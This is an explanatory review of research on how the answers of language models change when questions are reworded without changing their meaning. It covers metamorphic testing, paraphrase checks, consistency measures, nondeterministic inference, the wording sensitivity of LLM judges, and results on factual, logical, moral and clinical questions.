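Software engineers learned to test programs without knowing the right output long before language models existed. In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) considered a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily tell whether a route of length 34 from a to c is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from c to a must be the same. The tester can swap the endpoints and run the program again, and if the two distances differ, the program has a bug. The tester can also split the route at a point along the way and check that the shortest distances for the two parts add up to 34.

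This is metamorphic testing. It requires a relation between inputs and a relation that must then hold between outputs. If f(x) is the program's output for input x, the requirement for two inputs is

R_in(x₁, x₂) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), f(x₂)).

For rephrasing, R_in means "x₁ and x₂ mean the same thing" and R_out means "the answers agree". *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from logic. In one prompt, the premises are that all birds can fly and that Tweety is a bird, and the question is whether it follows that Tweety can fly. The other prompt replaces the first premise with the logically equivalent "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". A model fails the test if it accepts the conclusion in one prompt and rejects it in the other.

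Ribeiro and colleagues brought this kind of test to language software in 2020 with a framework named CheckList. Its invariance tests change the input in a way that should not affect the output. Its directional tests make a change, such as describing a more severe symptom, that should move the output in a known direction.

A failed invariance test proves a mistake only if the two inputs mean the same thing. CheckList relies largely on templates, and Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) object in *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* that templates can't guarantee this. Zhou and colleagues show how easily the meaning can change. A model correctly inferred "I own a car" from "My car has four wheels". When a routine word swap turned "car" into "vehicle" in the premise, the model answered "Unknown", which was also correct, but a careless test would have counted the changed answer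 as a failure.

### Checking that two texts mean the same

Recent studies often have a language model write the paraphrases of each question. For *Same Question, Different Answers*, researchers at the University of Maryland gave GPT-4.1-mini a different hint for each paraphrase, such as "reorder the clauses" or "adopt a casual tone". They discarded any paraphrase that shared 80% or more of its words with the original, since a near copy is unlikely to change the answer and would make the model being tested look more stable than it is.

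An obvious way to check the meaning is to compute a similarity score. An embedding model converts each text into a list of numbers, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists u and v,

u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The trouble is that texts on the same subject tend to point in similar directions. Alkaeed and colleagues note that "patient has chest pain" and "patient denies chest pain" may score as very similar, though one is the opposite of the other. The scores can also miss changes in timing or severity. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because an accurate translation into everyday English shares fewer words with the original than a copy with one "no" added, and may well get the lower score.

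Entailment is a better test. One text entails another if the other must be true whenever the first is. Researchers have trained models to estimate the probabilities that one text entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Entailment should be checked in both directions, because "a man of 65 has crushing chest pain" entails "a man has chest pain" even though the shorter text has lost the age and the severity. If each text entails the other, neither contains a fact that the other lacks. Two-way entailment would also catch the change from "car" to "vehicle", because not every vehicle is a car.

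Even a strict check lets some bad paraphrases through. The Maryland researchers required that each paraphrase and its original entail each other, and that a language model acting as a judge rate them as having the same meaning. People who reviewed a sample agreed with the checks 98.0% of the time for TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, but only 92.4% of the time for the word problems in GSM8K. The GSM8K problems had 8.4 paraphrases each on average, so if 7.6% of paraphrases were faulty and the faults fell at random, about half of the problems would have had at least one faulty paraphrase.

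To test how much faulty paraphrases mattered, the researchers also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, which raised the agreement with people to about 97.7%. GPT-4.1's answer to the original wording differed from its most common answer on 3.1% of the problems with the original filter and 2.0% with the stricter one. For the older GPT-3.5, the figure stayed at nearly 13%. Faulty paraphrases may therefore account for about a third of the changes measured in GPT-4.1.

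### Two thousand rewritten medical questions

Alkaeed and colleagues describe a particularly thorough procedure. They started with 200 multiple-choice questions, 100 from MedQA, which draws on American medical licensing exams, and 100 from a collection named DiagnosisQA. GPT-4o-mini rewrote each question in ten ways:

- spelling out abbreviations, or introducing them;
- turning clinical terms into everyday language, or the reverse;
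- reordering the sentence, or changing active voice to passive;
- asking the question differently;
- changing the style of documentation, or the format;
- removing redundant words.

The instructions prohibited any change to numbers, negation, timing, the side of the body, severity, drugs or doses. Only the description and question changed, while the answer options kept their wording and order. If a variant was too close to the original or to an earlier variant, the software requested a new one, up to three times.

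Three entailment models then compared each variant with its original. A variant passed if at least two of the three models gave it an entailment probability of at least 0.85 in both directions and a low probability of contradiction. Two LLM judges, GPT-5.2 and the medical model MedLLaMA3, reviewed the variants that passed, as did a licensed clinician who did not see the judges' verdicts. The clinician then re-examined the 23 variants that the judges had rejected and reinstated eight.

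| Stage | MedQA | DiagnosisQA | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variants written | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Passed the entailment check | 890 | 886 | 1,776 |
| Accepted by the LLM judges | 878 | 875 | 1,753 |
| Kept after the clinician's final review | 883 | 878 | 1,761 |

The clinician accepted about 99% of the variants that passed the entailment models, which is good evidence that the remaining variants preserve the meaning. It is weaker evidence that the filter is fair, because the models removed 224 of the 239 discarded variants and the clinician never reviewed those. If the models tended to reject rewrites that changed the wording a lot, such as translations into everyday language, the final set varies less than the language of real patients and doctors. Only one clinician reviewed the variants, so nobody knows how often a second would have agreed.

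### From outputs to numbers

To compare outputs, researchers first have to reduce each one to an answer. Alkaeed and colleagues ended the prompt with "Answer:" and took the letter from A to E to which the model gave the highest probability as the next token. This avoids random sampling and leaves no text to interpret. It also prevents the model from producing a chain-of-thought, so it tests the model's immediate choice and not the kind of reasoning that a hospital would probably use.

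The following invented example has five questions, each in an original wording and three rewordings.

| Question | Right answer | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | B |
| 2 | D | A | A | A | A |
| 3 | C | C | E | E | E |
| 4 | A | D | A | A | A |
| 5 | B | C | C | D | C |

The model gets two of the five questions right in every column, so its accuracy is 40% for every wording. But it answers question 3 correctly only in the original wording and question 4 only in the rewordings, so the gains and losses cancel out.

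Let aᵢⱼ be the model's answer to wording j of question i, with j = 0 for the original. Let k be the number of wordings, including the original. Let rᵢ be the right answer to question i and mᵢ the model's most common answer. I(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Each measure is an average over the questions.

| Measure | Quantity averaged | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate: the original answer differs from the most common one | I(aᵢ₀ ≠ mᵢ) | 40% |
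| Conflict rate: there are at least two different answers | I(aᵢⱼ ≠ aᵢₗ for some j and l) | 60% |
| Accuracy in at least one wording | maxⱼ I(aᵢⱼ = rᵢ) | 60% |
| Strict accuracy: right in every wording | minⱼ I(aᵢⱼ = rᵢ) | 20% |
| Sensitivity: share of rewordings that change the original answer | Σⱼ≥₁ I(aᵢⱼ ≠ aᵢ₀) / (k − 1) | 47% |
| Worst-case instability: right in some wordings and wrong in others | maxⱼ I(aᵢⱼ = rᵢ) − minⱼ I(aᵢⱼ = rᵢ) | 40% |

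The first four come from *Same Question, Different Answers*, and the last two are clinical measures from Alkaeed and colleagues. Worst-case instability is accuracy in at least one wording minus strict accuracy, here 60% − 20%. The Maryland researchers call the same quantity the reliability gap.

"Flip rate" could reasonably mean the mismatch rate (40% here), the conflict rate (60%) or the sensitivity (47%). The sensitivity also depends on which wording counts as the original. In questions 3 and 5, three of the four answers match. The original wording produced the odd answer in question 3, so all three rewordings count as changes. In question 5 a rewording produced it, so only that one counts.

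The number of wordings tested also affects some measures. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the original answer, the answer would change at least once for about 14% of questions after three rewordings and 40% after ten. Strict accuracy also falls as testers add wordings. Sensitivity would stay at 5%, which makes it easier to compare across studies.

The result also depends on what counts as an answer. For factual questions, the Maryland researchers compared grades (correct, incorrect or not attempted) rather than the answers themselves. Under that rule, question 5 has no conflict because C and D are both incorrect, so the conflict rate drops from 60% to 40%. For mathematical problems, they calculated some measures both ways.

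A tester can compute the mismatch rate, conflict rate and sensitivity without an answer key by comparing the answers with each other, but these measures show only some of the errors. In the example, 12 of the 20 answers are wrong according to the key, while the conflicts prove only that at least three are, one each for questions 3, 4 and 5.

The remaining clinical measure, confidence change, is meant to detect instability that hasn't yet affected the answer. Let C(p) be the probability of the model's preferred option for the original question p, and let V(p) be the set of its n variants. Then

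ΔC(p) = (1/n) Σ |C(p) − C(p′)|, summed over all p′ in V(p).

If the confidence is 0.9 for the original and 0.8, 0.9 and 0.6 for three variants, ΔC is about 0.13. The formula doesn't account for which option the model prefers. A model that switches from surgery with probability 0.7 to radiation with probability 0.7 has a confidence change of zero, so the measure is useful only alongside the others.

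### The retest baseline

In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), Thinking Machines Lab explained the main reason identical prompts can give different outputs even at temperature zero. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can affect the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 each time, while 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010.

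A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The software may add the same numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Thinking Machines Lab found that a chip repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results every time, which is evidence against the popular explanation that results vary because the chip's many cores finish in an unpredictable order. The calculation is repeatable for a given batch, but users can't control who else is using the server.

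Such tiny differences affect the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B on the same sequences alone and in batches of 32. Rerunning the sequences alone changed nothing, but batching them changed the highest-scoring token in 62 of 32,640 predictions (0.19%). All 62 were among the 4.3% of predictions in which the top two tokens had almost equal scores.

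Even a rate of 0.19% can matter, because each changed token becomes part of the text from which the model continues. In a GSM8K test without the special training that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty propose as a remedy, 53.8% of the written solutions differed somewhere between the two batch sizes. Many of them may still have reached the same final answer. But according to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), Atil and colleagues found that accuracy on the same test could vary by ten percentage points or more between runs at temperature zero. Reasoning models have many opportunities to diverge because they write long chains.

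Researchers who run an open model themselves can avoid the problem. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that gives the same output whatever the batch. An ordinary setup can pass one test of repeatability and fail another. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found a model perfectly repeatable with sequences of 512 tokens but not, at some batch sizes, with 384. Users of a commercial service usually can't control any of this. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested four GPT models through such a service, so greedy decoding alone doesn't rule out server noise in its results.

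The practical solution is to measure a retest baseline. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, ran each item four times, twice in each of two wordings, and subtracted the agreement between identical prompts from the agreement between different ones. Let pₗ and qₗ be the probabilities that the model gives answer l under the two wordings. Two runs with different wordings agree with probability Σ pₗqₗ, and two runs with the same wording agree on average with probability ½(Σ pₗ² + Σ qₗ²). The difference is

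Σ pₗqₗ − ½(Σ pₗ² + Σ qₗ²) = −½ Σ (pₗ − qₗ)².

The effect of rewording can be measured as how much more often two answers conflict when the prompts are worded differently than when they are identical. This difference is zero only if the wording doesn't affect the probability of each answer. Suppose a model recommends surgery 90% of the time under one wording and 60% under the other, and otherwise recommends radiation. Its answers conflict 42% of the time when the wordings differ and 33% of the time, on average, when they are the same, so rewording adds only nine percentage points.

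Nine points may seem little for such a large shift in advice, but subtraction tends to hide the effect of wording when answers are noisy. If a model often gives different answers to the same prompt, rewording has less agreement to reduce. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion where agreement between identical prompts is below 90%. They saw this problem when they used Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the coherence of summaries. When they ran it inside agent software instead of calling it directly, agreement between identical prompts fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and agreement between different wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The estimated effect of rewording shrank from 21 points to 12, although the ratings had become less reliable by both measures.

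A fair baseline also needs as many runs as there are wordings. If a study counts the questions that get any conflicting answers across ten wordings, it should compare that count with the count from ten runs of one wording, since two runs have far fewer chances to differ.

### Errors in the scoring

Rigid scoring can make an answer seem to change when only its phrasing has. If a program looks for an exact match with "myocardial infarction", a model that writes that term for one wording of a question and "heart attack" for another appears to have changed its diagnosis. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from this and similar scoring methods, and that using an LLM judge reduces it. A judge can recognise that two phrases name the same disease, and it may be the only practical way to score long recommendations.

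However, LLM judges are themselves sensitive to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 of them on 880 items that people had already labelled, changing only the instructions. One version asked "Is this statement factually correct?" and another "Is the following statement accurate?", and both required a yes-or-no answer. The table gives the average loss of agreement beyond the retest baseline, excluding judges whose baseline was too noisy.

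| What the judge decides | Loss of agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| How coherent a summary is, from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Whether a statement is factually correct | 5.7 points |
| Which of two responses people preferred | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 3.4 points |

Much of the instability in the coherence ratings comes from the five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points. When they accounted for models from one company tending to behave alike, only the losses for coherence and factual correctness were clearly above two points, the smallest effect they considered meaningful. None of the 25 judges were from OpenAI.

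These figures don't translate directly into false flips, because a study of rephrasing can keep the judge's instructions the same while the answers vary in wording, and *JudgeSense* did not reword the material being judged. But even if a judge misgraded only 3% of answers at random, a model that was always right would appear to contradict itself on about 6% of pairs of answers and 26% of sets of ten. *Same Question, Different Answers* reduced the risk of grading errors by using four judges and accepting a grade only if at least three agreed, including both from OpenAI.

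Scoring can also make a model look more stable than it is. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of *JudgeSense* partly because, when judges had to choose between two candidates, the better one always came first. A judge that answered "A" every time would have seemed both accurate and perfectly consistent. The new version presents each pair in both orders. Someone checking a rephrasing study by hand should also read some of the answers scored as unchanged, because any changes the scoring missed will be among them.

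## How often do answers change on factual, mathematical and moral questions?

Rephrasing a whole test usually has little effect on a model's score, but it changes many of the individual answers. The best evidence comes from *Same Question, Different Answers*, published in July 2026. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models on questions from SimpleQA, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of harder math problems. The models were four from OpenAI, up to GPT-4.1, two Llama models from Meta, and seven Qwen models from Alibaba with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. All used greedy decoding.

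Average accuracy on the paraphrases was mostly within five percentage points of that on the original wording, and never more than 7.3 points away. But in the worst cases, a model's most common result across the paraphrases differed from its result on the original wording for 23% of questions, and its results conflicted for more than 47%. The highest figures all came from Qwen 3 models with 4 billion parameters or fewer. GPT-4.1 was more consistent, particularly in mathematics.

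| GPT-4.1 | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy of most common result | Mismatch rate | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

The first row shows how a score can stay almost the same while the answers change. GPT-4.1 got about 398 of 1,040 SimpleQA questions right in the original wording. On the paraphrases, its most common result was no longer correct for 11.3% of those 398 questions (about 45), but it was now correct for 7.2% of the other 642 (about 46). The score therefore rose by one question, although 91 questions had switched between right and not right. On another 54 or so, the model switched between answering wrongly and declining to answer, so the result changed on 13.9% of all questions.

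Switches between answering and declining matter more for weaker models. Qwen 3 0.6B got none of the SimpleQA questions right in the original wording, but it had a mismatch rate of 9.1% because it sometimes guessed and sometimes declined. Qwen 2.5 7B had a rate of only 1.8%, mainly because it declined about 97% of the questions however they were worded. A low rate on SimpleQA may therefore mean only that a model rarely tries to answer.

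The faulty paraphrases that human reviewers found in GSM8K seem to have lowered the scores too. Average accuracy there fell by 3.3 to 6.4 points for all 13 models, strong or weak, while the accuracy of the most common answer changed less. We would expect this if many problems had a few paraphrases that changed the question, since a single bad paraphrase lowers the average but rarely changes the most common answer.

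The conflict rates are also less certain than the mismatch rates, because the paper's tables are not fully consistent. One breakdown implies that GPT-4.1 had conflicts on 39% of SimpleQA questions, not 29.7%. GPT-4.1's strict accuracy on GSM8K is 70.0% in one table and 87.2% in another, and neither fits a conflict rate of 15.1%. The paper also lacks a retest baseline.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

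Users can turn long chain-of-thought on or off in Qwen 3 models, so each model can be compared with and without it. The table gives the mismatch rates from *Same Question, Different Answers*, first with reasoning off and then on.

| Parameters | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 9.1% → 28.4% | 21.9% → 20.0% | 17.7% → 12.5% | 23.3% → 11.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 21.8% → 13.7% | 23.1% → 17.7% | 11.4% → 7.2% | 11.9% → 1.6% |
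| 4 billion | 20.3% → 18.8% | 19.0% → 10.9% | 5.7% → 3.8% | 7.3% → 3.0% |
| 8 billion | 16.3% → 20.2% | 15.7% → 8.0% | 4.8% → 2.8% | 8.4% → 2.2% |
| 14 billion | 16.3% → 19.2% | 11.7% → 9.9% | 3.3% → 3.1% | 5.6% → 2.9% |
| 32 billion | 15.0% → 20.5% | 13.7% → 9.5% | 4.1% → 3.1% | 6.2% → 2.1% |

Larger models were generally steadier, although without reasoning the largest did slightly worse than the 14-billion-parameter model on three of the four benchmarks. Reasoning lowered the mismatch rate at every size on TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH-500. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts that a model can't work out if it never learned them, reasoning raised the rate for four of the six sizes. The 32-billion-parameter model answered only about 4% of the SimpleQA questions correctly with or without reasoning, so most of its changes must have been between guessing and declining to answer.

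The comparison may overstate the benefit of reasoning on TruthfulQA. The 32-billion-parameter model had usable results for 388 questions with reasoning off but only 275 with it on. If the missing questions were hard, the remaining set was easier. On GSM8K the counts were almost equal (970 and 967), and the improvement was only one percentage point.

### Is the instability an artefact of scoring?

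In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested their claim that rigid scoring exaggerates sensitivity to prompts. They gave seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, questions from six benchmarks in 12 templates. The questions stayed the same, but the templates, which are the text around a question, differed in how they worded the instructions, how they requested the answer and whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers.

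Their most striking result concerns Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, on the multiple-choice science questions of ARC-Challenge. Under the usual scoring, a program compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options and ignores its written answer. Gemma's accuracy then ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When an LLM judge graded the written answers instead, the standard deviation was half a point. Guessing among four options would score about 25%, so with some templates the usual scoring evidently failed to detect that the model could answer the questions.

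Rigid scoring also made the models' rankings less consistent between templates. Among the four openly available models, the average rank correlation between templates on ARC-Challenge was 0.30 with the program and 0.92 with the judge, where 1 means the same order every time. A careful program can do as well as a judge. On MATH, the scoring software could recognise equivalent expressions such as 1/4 and 0.25, and the rank correlation was 0.96 by either method. A judge can also add variation. The standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash on ARC-Challenge was 0.005 with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but 0.020 when Gemini graded its own answers.

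This convincingly explains the large swings in average scores. It explains much less about individual answers, where the human annotation in the same paper suggests the opposite. For each benchmark, annotators graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The last column gives the share of questions the model got right every time or wrong every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
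|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2-9B | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2-9B | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2-9B | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

These figures mean that whether the model was right depended on the template for 27% of all the questions, and for 48% of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. People graded the answers, so rigid answer matching can't explain the differences. Hua and colleagues nevertheless regard the figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact.

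A model's accuracy can have a tiny standard deviation across templates even when many of its answers change. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and the model's correctness is fixed on 860 of them, while each of the other 140 independently has a 50% chance of being answered correctly under each template. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(140 × ½ × ½), which is about 5.9 questions or 0.6 percentage points. This is close to the half point measured for Gemma on ARC-Challenge, where the annotators found that correctness varied on 14% of the questions. The average is steady because independent gains and losses largely cancel, as they did for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA.

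The two studies also agree where they overlap. For GPT-4.1-mini on SimpleQA, correctness varied on 12% of questions across the 12 templates, and on 14% across the paraphrases in *Same Question, Different Answers*, which also used LLM judges for this benchmark. The 12% is only six questions, so the agreement may be partly luck. Neither study measured how often correctness changes when the same wording is repeated, but the variation evidently persists even with better scoring.

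### Scores and rankings on multiple-choice tests

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports the view that rankings are robust. It tested 34 models on nearly 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each question, and the answer options kept their wording and order. On average, models gave at least two different answers across the original and its paraphrases for 15% to 30% of questions, depending on the benchmark.

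To measure the effect on scores, the researchers assembled 1,000 versions of each test by choosing one wording of every question at random. On MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, 28 of the 34 models had an original score above the middle half of their scores on these versions. Five had an original score within that middle half, and one had a score below it. The order of the models hardly changed. Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so more than 95% of pairs kept their order.

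More accurate models tended to be more consistent among those with more than 15 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79), but less consistent among the smaller ones (−0.51). The six weakest models account for at least part of the negative correlation. They scored almost identically on every benchmark, averaging about 24%, probably because they picked the same option number for every question, which would make them perfectly consistent.

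The figure of 15% to 30% may well be too high for faithful paraphrases, because Lunardi and colleagues did not check by hand or with entailment models that their paraphrases kept the original meaning. Answers became steadily more varied as they added paraphrases, which they take as a sign of quality, but faulty paraphrases would have the same effect. They also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment naturally. That is risky for HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, where the task is to choose the right continuation of an unfinished passage.

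### Logically equivalent problems

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues published tests of six models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Each problem gives some premises and a conclusion, and the model must say whether the conclusion is true, false or unknown. To change the wording without changing the logic, the researchers took a version of the problem in formal notation, applied a rule that preserves its meaning, and had a language model translate the result into English. They used 3,091 pairs of problems and 20 kinds of change in four groups. The table shows how often the two answers in a pair conflicted.

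| Change | Six models | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premises reordered, repeated, merged or split, or an irrelevant one added | 16.3% | 19.1% | 10.6% |
| A statement rewritten, such as "if A then B" as "not A, or B" | 24.8% | 25.0% | 21.4% |
| Names replaced, such as "social media application" by "property P" | 33.1% | 32.0% | 31.8% |
| Conclusion extended or doubly negated | 33.8% | 39.2% | 29.7% |
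| All changes | 24.9% | 26.8% | 20.8% |

GPT-5.2 got 73.3% of the original problems right but got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. For Claude, the figures were 73.5% and 61.0%.

These rates are too high to serve as estimates for everyday rewording. One test problem extends a conclusion about TikTok with "or five times five equals one", which hardly anyone would write. The addition makes no logical difference, but a reader might wonder why it is there. Replacing a familiar name with a letter also removes a cue that people use when they reason. The changes to the premises are closer to those an ordinary writer might make, and they caused the fewest conflicts. Again, there was no retest baseline.

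Most of the conflicts seem genuine. The researchers sampled 360 of the 4,613 they had found and asked GPT-5.4 to look for translations that had altered the logic. It flagged 54, and human reviewers confirmed that four of these had. One further conflict came from misreading a model's output, so five of the 360 were false reports, a rate of 1.4%. Since people checked only the flagged translations, this rate excludes any errors GPT-5.4 missed.

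Conflict rates are harder to use as a measure of quality because they rose in five of the six models, and stayed level in the other, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The rate rose most in DeepSeek Reasoner.

| DeepSeek Reasoner | Prompt without request for steps | Prompt with request for steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers right | 49.9% | 56.7% |
| Answers conflict | 20.7% | 29.4% |
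| Same wrong answer twice | 29.4% | 13.9% |

The better prompt made the model more accurate but less stable. The share of pairs with the same wrong answer fell by more than half, while the shares with the same correct answer and with conflicting answers both grew. A developer who looked only at conflicts would have rejected this prompt.

### Moral choices

Conflicting answers to a moral question don't necessarily involve an error, but they undermine claims about what a model values. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, examined such claims using dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. A model might have to choose between the deaths of three elderly pedestrians and those of three younger passengers.

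An earlier study by Takemoto used dilemmas of this kind to measure what models value. Oh and Demberg found that its "Case 1" option favoured pets over people about three times as often as the reverse, so a model that always picked Case 1 would seem to care more about pets. When they replaced "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)", nearly all the apparent preferences of Llama-2-7B reversed, because the model had been responding largely to the labels.

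The researchers then balanced the options and put 50,000 dilemmas to four openly available models in 16 formats. They used both pairs of labels, swapped the order of the labels or the stories, changed the punctuation and rewrote parts of the instructions. Llama-3.1-70B, the largest of the four, made the same choice in all 16 formats in 12.6% of dilemmas, and the smaller models did so in less than 2%. On an easy control question, whether to kill the pedestrians or spare them, Llama-3.1-70B was right in all 16 formats 64.5% of the time.

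The 12.6% is weaker evidence that format matters than it seems, because the models sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.6. A model that chose one option with a probability of 90% in every format would give 16 identical answers only about 19% of the time (0.9¹⁶), even if the format had no effect. Comparing one format with another is more informative. With the "Case" labels, separating the parts of the prompt with double bars changed 10.9% of Llama-3.1-70B's choices, while printing "Case 2" before "Case 1" changed 36.7%. Random sampling affects both figures, so the unusual label order must have had a large effect.

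How often answers changed also depended on who could be saved. Oh and Demberg compared Llama-3.1-70B's choices across three formats at a time, using dilemmas in which the two groups differed in a single respect. The three answers disagreed in 16% of cases on average when the choice was between people and pets, and in 70% when it was between men and women, close to the 75% expected from three coin tosses. Oh and Demberg conclude that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in dilemmas. The failures on the easy control question count against the models, but having no preference between saving men and saving women is arguably the right attitude, and forcing a choice makes it look like inconsistency. Llama-2-13B usually refused to choose, which the researchers consider a good response, but they had to exclude it because it gave too few valid answers.

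More recent models still vary in their answers to such questions, even when the prompt stays the same. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (Li, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) describes 285 scenarios in which a person or animal is in little danger while an object is about to be damaged. In one, a cat jumps down onto a thick carpet just as a porcelain cup falls towards a tiled floor, and there is time to deal with only one. The researchers ran each prompt four times with little or no reasoning. The table shows how often a model made no conflicting choices across the four runs.

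| Model | Scenarios without conflicting choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 31.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | 24.9% |

These figures measure repeatability. For MiniMax M3, they imply a retest baseline of conflicts in about three quarters of the scenarios over four runs.

Changing the facts had a much clearer effect. In ten further scenarios the person or animal was in real danger, as when the cat falls from a high balcony and the cup falls towards a padded box. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 chose the endangered person or animal in all 40 runs. Li and colleagues also tested a limited form of rewording on two other models. They took conversations in which the model had already stated that the object was at greater risk, and paraphrased those statements, but not the question, before asking for a decision.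 On average, Qwen3.5-27B then chose the object 38.8% of the time, compared with 39.8% before, and dots3-note-prev chose it 91.4% of the time, compared with 97.1% before.

None of these six studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The most recent models they tested on reworded questions were GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and those questions were logic puzzles. For factual and mathematical questions, the most recent models tested were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3.

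## How often do clinical recommendations change with the wording?

When researchers reword medical exam questions without changing their meaning, small open models change their answers for about one rewording in eight. Three of the strongest models of early 2026 changed their usual treatment recommendation in fewer than 9% of runs, and some of those changes were ordinary variation between runs. Other clinical studies report much larger effects, but several changed more than the wording. They made the patient sound unsure, removed the patient's gender or turned a case description into a dialogue, and some of these changes could give a doctor a reason to decide differently.

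### Exam questions in other words

Alkaeed and colleagues made the most carefully checked measurement of how rewording alone affects answers. They tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, seven general and nine with extra medical training, on their 1,761 approved variants. Depending on the model and the question set, an average of 7% to 17% of the variants changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of the questions, the model was right in at least one wording and wrong in another. Changing how the question was asked was among the most disruptive changes, and so was translating clinical terms into everyday language, especially on MedQA. Spelling out an abbreviation or switching to the passive voice had less effect. Patients mostly write in everyday language, so they may get different answers than they would if they used clinical terms.

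Medical training didn't reliably help. The table compares four general models with medical models of similar size from the same family. Each cell lists the general model first.

| MedQA questions | Accuracy | Rewordings that changed the answer | Questions right in some wordings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B → MedQwen 2.5 7B | 49% → 52% | 7% → 13% | 18% → 32% |
| Mistral 7B → BioMistral 7B | 38% → 36% | 15% → 14% | 27% → 28% |
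| Llama 3.1 8B → MedLLaMA 3 8B | 66% → 51% | 12% → 16% | 26% → 29% |
| Qwen 3 8B → Qwen 3 8B Biomedical | 56% → 72% | 12% → 15% | 32% → 37% |

On these questions, three of the four medical models changed their answers more often than their general counterparts did. On DiagnosisQA, three of the four changed them slightly less often, but none of those differences was large enough to rule out chance.

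Greater accuracy didn't guarantee stability either. Qwen 3 8B Biomedical had the best MedQA score of all 16 models and also the largest share of questions on which its correctness varied. Qwen 2.5 1.5B had the smallest share, 15%, but it had few right answers that could become wrong, because it got only 29% of the questions right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

Sampling noise can't explain these changes, because the researchers scored the probabilities of the answer letters instead of sampling answers. But the same method made Gemma-2-9B look far less stable than its written answers were. The researchers also ran the models in a compressed form, with four bits per parameter. When Alkaeed and colleagues repeated the test on eight models at full precision, the average share of DiagnosisQA questions that a model got right under some wordings and wrong under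 others fell from 27% to 22%, while the share on MedQA hardly changed. The published rates may therefore be somewhat too high for the same models in ordinary use.

An answer that stays the same across every wording of a question may be no more likely to be right. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency in Small Open-Source Language Models*, tested five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters on 600 questions in five styles. The styles were the original, a formal version, a simple one, the bare question, and a version that told the model to answer as a physician, which is more than a rewording. Google's Gemma 2 was the steadiest model on MedQA, giving the same answer in all five styles for 127 of 200 questions. Of those 127 answers, 77 were wrong, so Gemma was right 39% of the time when all five answers agreed, compared with 40% over all the questions.

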